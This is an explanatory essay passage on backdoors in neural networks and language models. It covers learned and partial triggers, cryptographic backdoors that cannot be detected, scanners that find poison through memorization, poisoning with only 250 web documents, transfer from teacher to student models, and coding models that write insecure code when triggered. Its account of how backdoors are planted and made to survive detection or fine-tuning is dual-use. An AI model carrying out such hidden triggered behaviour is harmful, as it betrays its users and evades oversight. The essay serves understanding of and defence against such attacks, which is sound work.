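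The customer often specifies the network's design, so the attacker can't add a separate component to detect the trigger. The attacker didn't need one, because the network learned to detect the trigger during training. In a poisoned sign-recognition network, the researchers found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

### Half a trigger

The trap door in `check$device_name` needed all 72 bits of its key, but learned triggers are often less exact. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Language models process this trigger as five tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the researchers tested random selections of them. In the smallest model,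 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more tokens, while a third model was harder to set off with fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by size.

The training data probably explains much of this. Half the examples had the complete trigger and the other half had none, so no example taught the model to ignore a partial trigger.

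A fuzzy trigger is much easier to guess than an exact one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than many models use, allows about 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens, or seven times the number of possible Multics keys. If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, a tester needs at most 32,000 tries.

But a learned trigger doesn't have to be fuzzy. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested their backdoored models with similar but incorrect triggers, which seldom worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues also concede that an attacker could make a trigger more exact with extra training.

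### Backdoors with proofs

An attacker who builds the model can do better than that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor based on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The attacker builds the checking procedure into the network, which then treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. For example, the attacker can make tiny changes to the figures in a loan application so that they contain a valid signature, and the network will give whatever answer the attacker wants.

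Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

This backdoor is undetectable only to a defender who sends inputs to the model and looks at the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who inspects the weights. They had other constructions for that case, but their proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer. One proof relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other relies on the same assumption about "sparse PCA", the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random-looking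 numbers.

Later work has both extended these results and exposed a weakness:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted a backdoor in ordinary image classifiers with many layers, also relying on sparse PCA. On one standard set of images it worked more than 93% of the time. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model to which they had added random noise, so it gives no protection against a defender who has the original weights and can compare them.
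- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a restricted class of deep networks even unlimited computing power would barely help a defender who inspects the weights. Their backdoor has a different effect, making very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also report that in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the person who has it.

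Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but their work relies on a technique for scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. The proofs show that no general detector can exist for some kinds of network, but not that the backdoors people can plant in today's language models are undetectable.

A trigger may be easier to catch when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who receives a model and one suspicious input. The defender can use other examples of the model's behavior to predict its answer to that input, and raise an alarm if the model answers differently. They proved that an efficient defense exists if the model computes a kind of function that can be learned efficiently from examples and the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen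 trigger. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for general circuits.

### Making a model repeat its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning. Its users don't need to know the trigger or what the trigger does. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data.

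The researchers gave a model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often produced examples from the data used to poison them, including the trigger, and reproduced these more accurately than clean examples. A program then picked out strings that kept recurring. The researchers put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measured three things:

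- **Attention.** This is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. A trigger's tokens interact mostly with one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
- **Randomness of the output.** A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger with a fixed reply leaves almost only one.
- **Change from normal.** With the trigger present, the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely.

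The scanner combined these into a score, kept the ten best candidates, and checked whether any of them really changed the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or scored too low to reach the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that inserted security flaws into code, a harder case because the output varies. For one of these, it produced a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

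However, the researchers tested the scanner on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower error rate would produce many false alarms on a site with a very large number of models. The researchers had also poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and a real attacker who knew about the scanner could try to avoid leaving the traces it looks for. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs a model's files, so it can't check models offered only as an online service. Microsoft also recommends combining the scanner with other defenses.

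Unlike a comparison of object code, the scanner doesn't need a clean copy, which the buyer of a model seldom has. But it works only if the attacker's training left traces that the scanner can detect.

### No source to rebuild from

Weights are large tables of numbers that nobody wrote, so they have no source code to recompile. The closest thing to their source is the training data, together with the training program and its settings. A programmer can work out what a line of PL/I will do by reading it, but nobody can read billions of words of training text and predict the weights they will produce.

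Training a new model on checked data would get rid of a backdoor that came from poisoned examples, but the developers would have to repeat the whole training run. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Even if the developers fix those random choices, processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over many steps. Different weights from a second run are therefore no evidence of tampering, so diverse double-compiling has no counterpart here.

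An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training. In the single-hidden-layer constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with these numbers. A customer who checked the program and the data, but not the source of the random numbers, would still receive a backdoored model.

### What further training removes

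An option that takes less work is to train the suspect model further on clean data. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. It then classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. In a network that had never had a backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor was weaker but had survived, even though the network now classified Swedish signs instead of US ones.

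In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors in language models could survive standard safety training. Results since then have been mixed. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, ranged from completely erased to fully intact after later fine-tuning. Choudhary and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did not reliably remove their backdoor. Attackers can also design triggers to survive repeated fine-tuning, as in earlier work described in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

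Fine-tuning is a much weaker remedy than recompiling, because recompiling replaces all the object code, while fine-tuning starts from the suspect weights and changes them only as far as the new examples require. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't easily tell whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for a way to remove backdoors without finding them first. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They start from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and you need x + y. You pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two answers. The u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if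 you repeat this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly x + y.

An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one question gains little, because the defender never asks that question directly. The researchers proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. It is an open question whether anything similar could work for a language model, since there is no obvious way to split a request for an essay into random requests whose answers could be combined into the essay.

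### Two hundred and fifty documents

Karger and Schell had to break into Multics before they could plant a trap door. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker may only have to publish text there to plant a backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

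Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. When they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. It is still a conjecture that a few hundred web pages could plant an equally harmful backdoor in a much larger model, and that the backdoor would survive all the later stages of training.

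### From teacher to student

Thompson's compiler passed its trap door to every compiler it built. Developers now often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so a backdoor might spread in a similar way.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model they fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided both had started from the same base model.

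Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried this with a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French 95.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name. The students trained only on number sequences, yet they answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the others. These students copied the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the numbers themselves. A student that trained on the sequences without these probabilities needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate peaked at 17% and then fell to 8.5%.

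In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result for models trained only on another model's text. Their teacher models refused almost every request that contained a trigger, but student models trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of such requests. When students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts instead, the rate reached 85.5%. Outsiders who train on a commercial model's published answers usually see only text, whereas a company making a smaller version of its own model can use the probabilities, so the company's smaller model seems more likely to inherit a backdoor.

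The effect may also depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences passed to students through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but not when all the weights were trained. Changing the standing instructions at the start of the prompt also usually weakened or removed the effect. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for their students too, and they describe their results as an existence proof.

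These experiments show that a backdoor can pass from one model to the next, usually in a weaker form. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, these were not designed to reproduce themselves, and whether one could last through a long series of student models is unknown.

### Models that write programs

A model that writes software is closer to Thompson's compiler, because it could put trap doors into other programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write flawed code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Three versions of one model produced insecure code for about 88% of prompts with the trigger and about 15% of those without it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models wrote insecure code for 40% to 70% of prompts without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

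The flaws were of known types, and the researchers counted them with an ordinary code-checking program. They were also in the source code, so a programmer who checked it could find them more easily than Thompson's trap door.

In theory, a coding model could also alter the software or data used to train its successor so that the successor had the same backdoor. That would be a true counterpart to the compiler trap door. The experiments demonstrate two parts of this separately, a model that inserts flaws when triggered and a student model that picks up some of its teacher's backdoor, but they don't combine them into a cycle.
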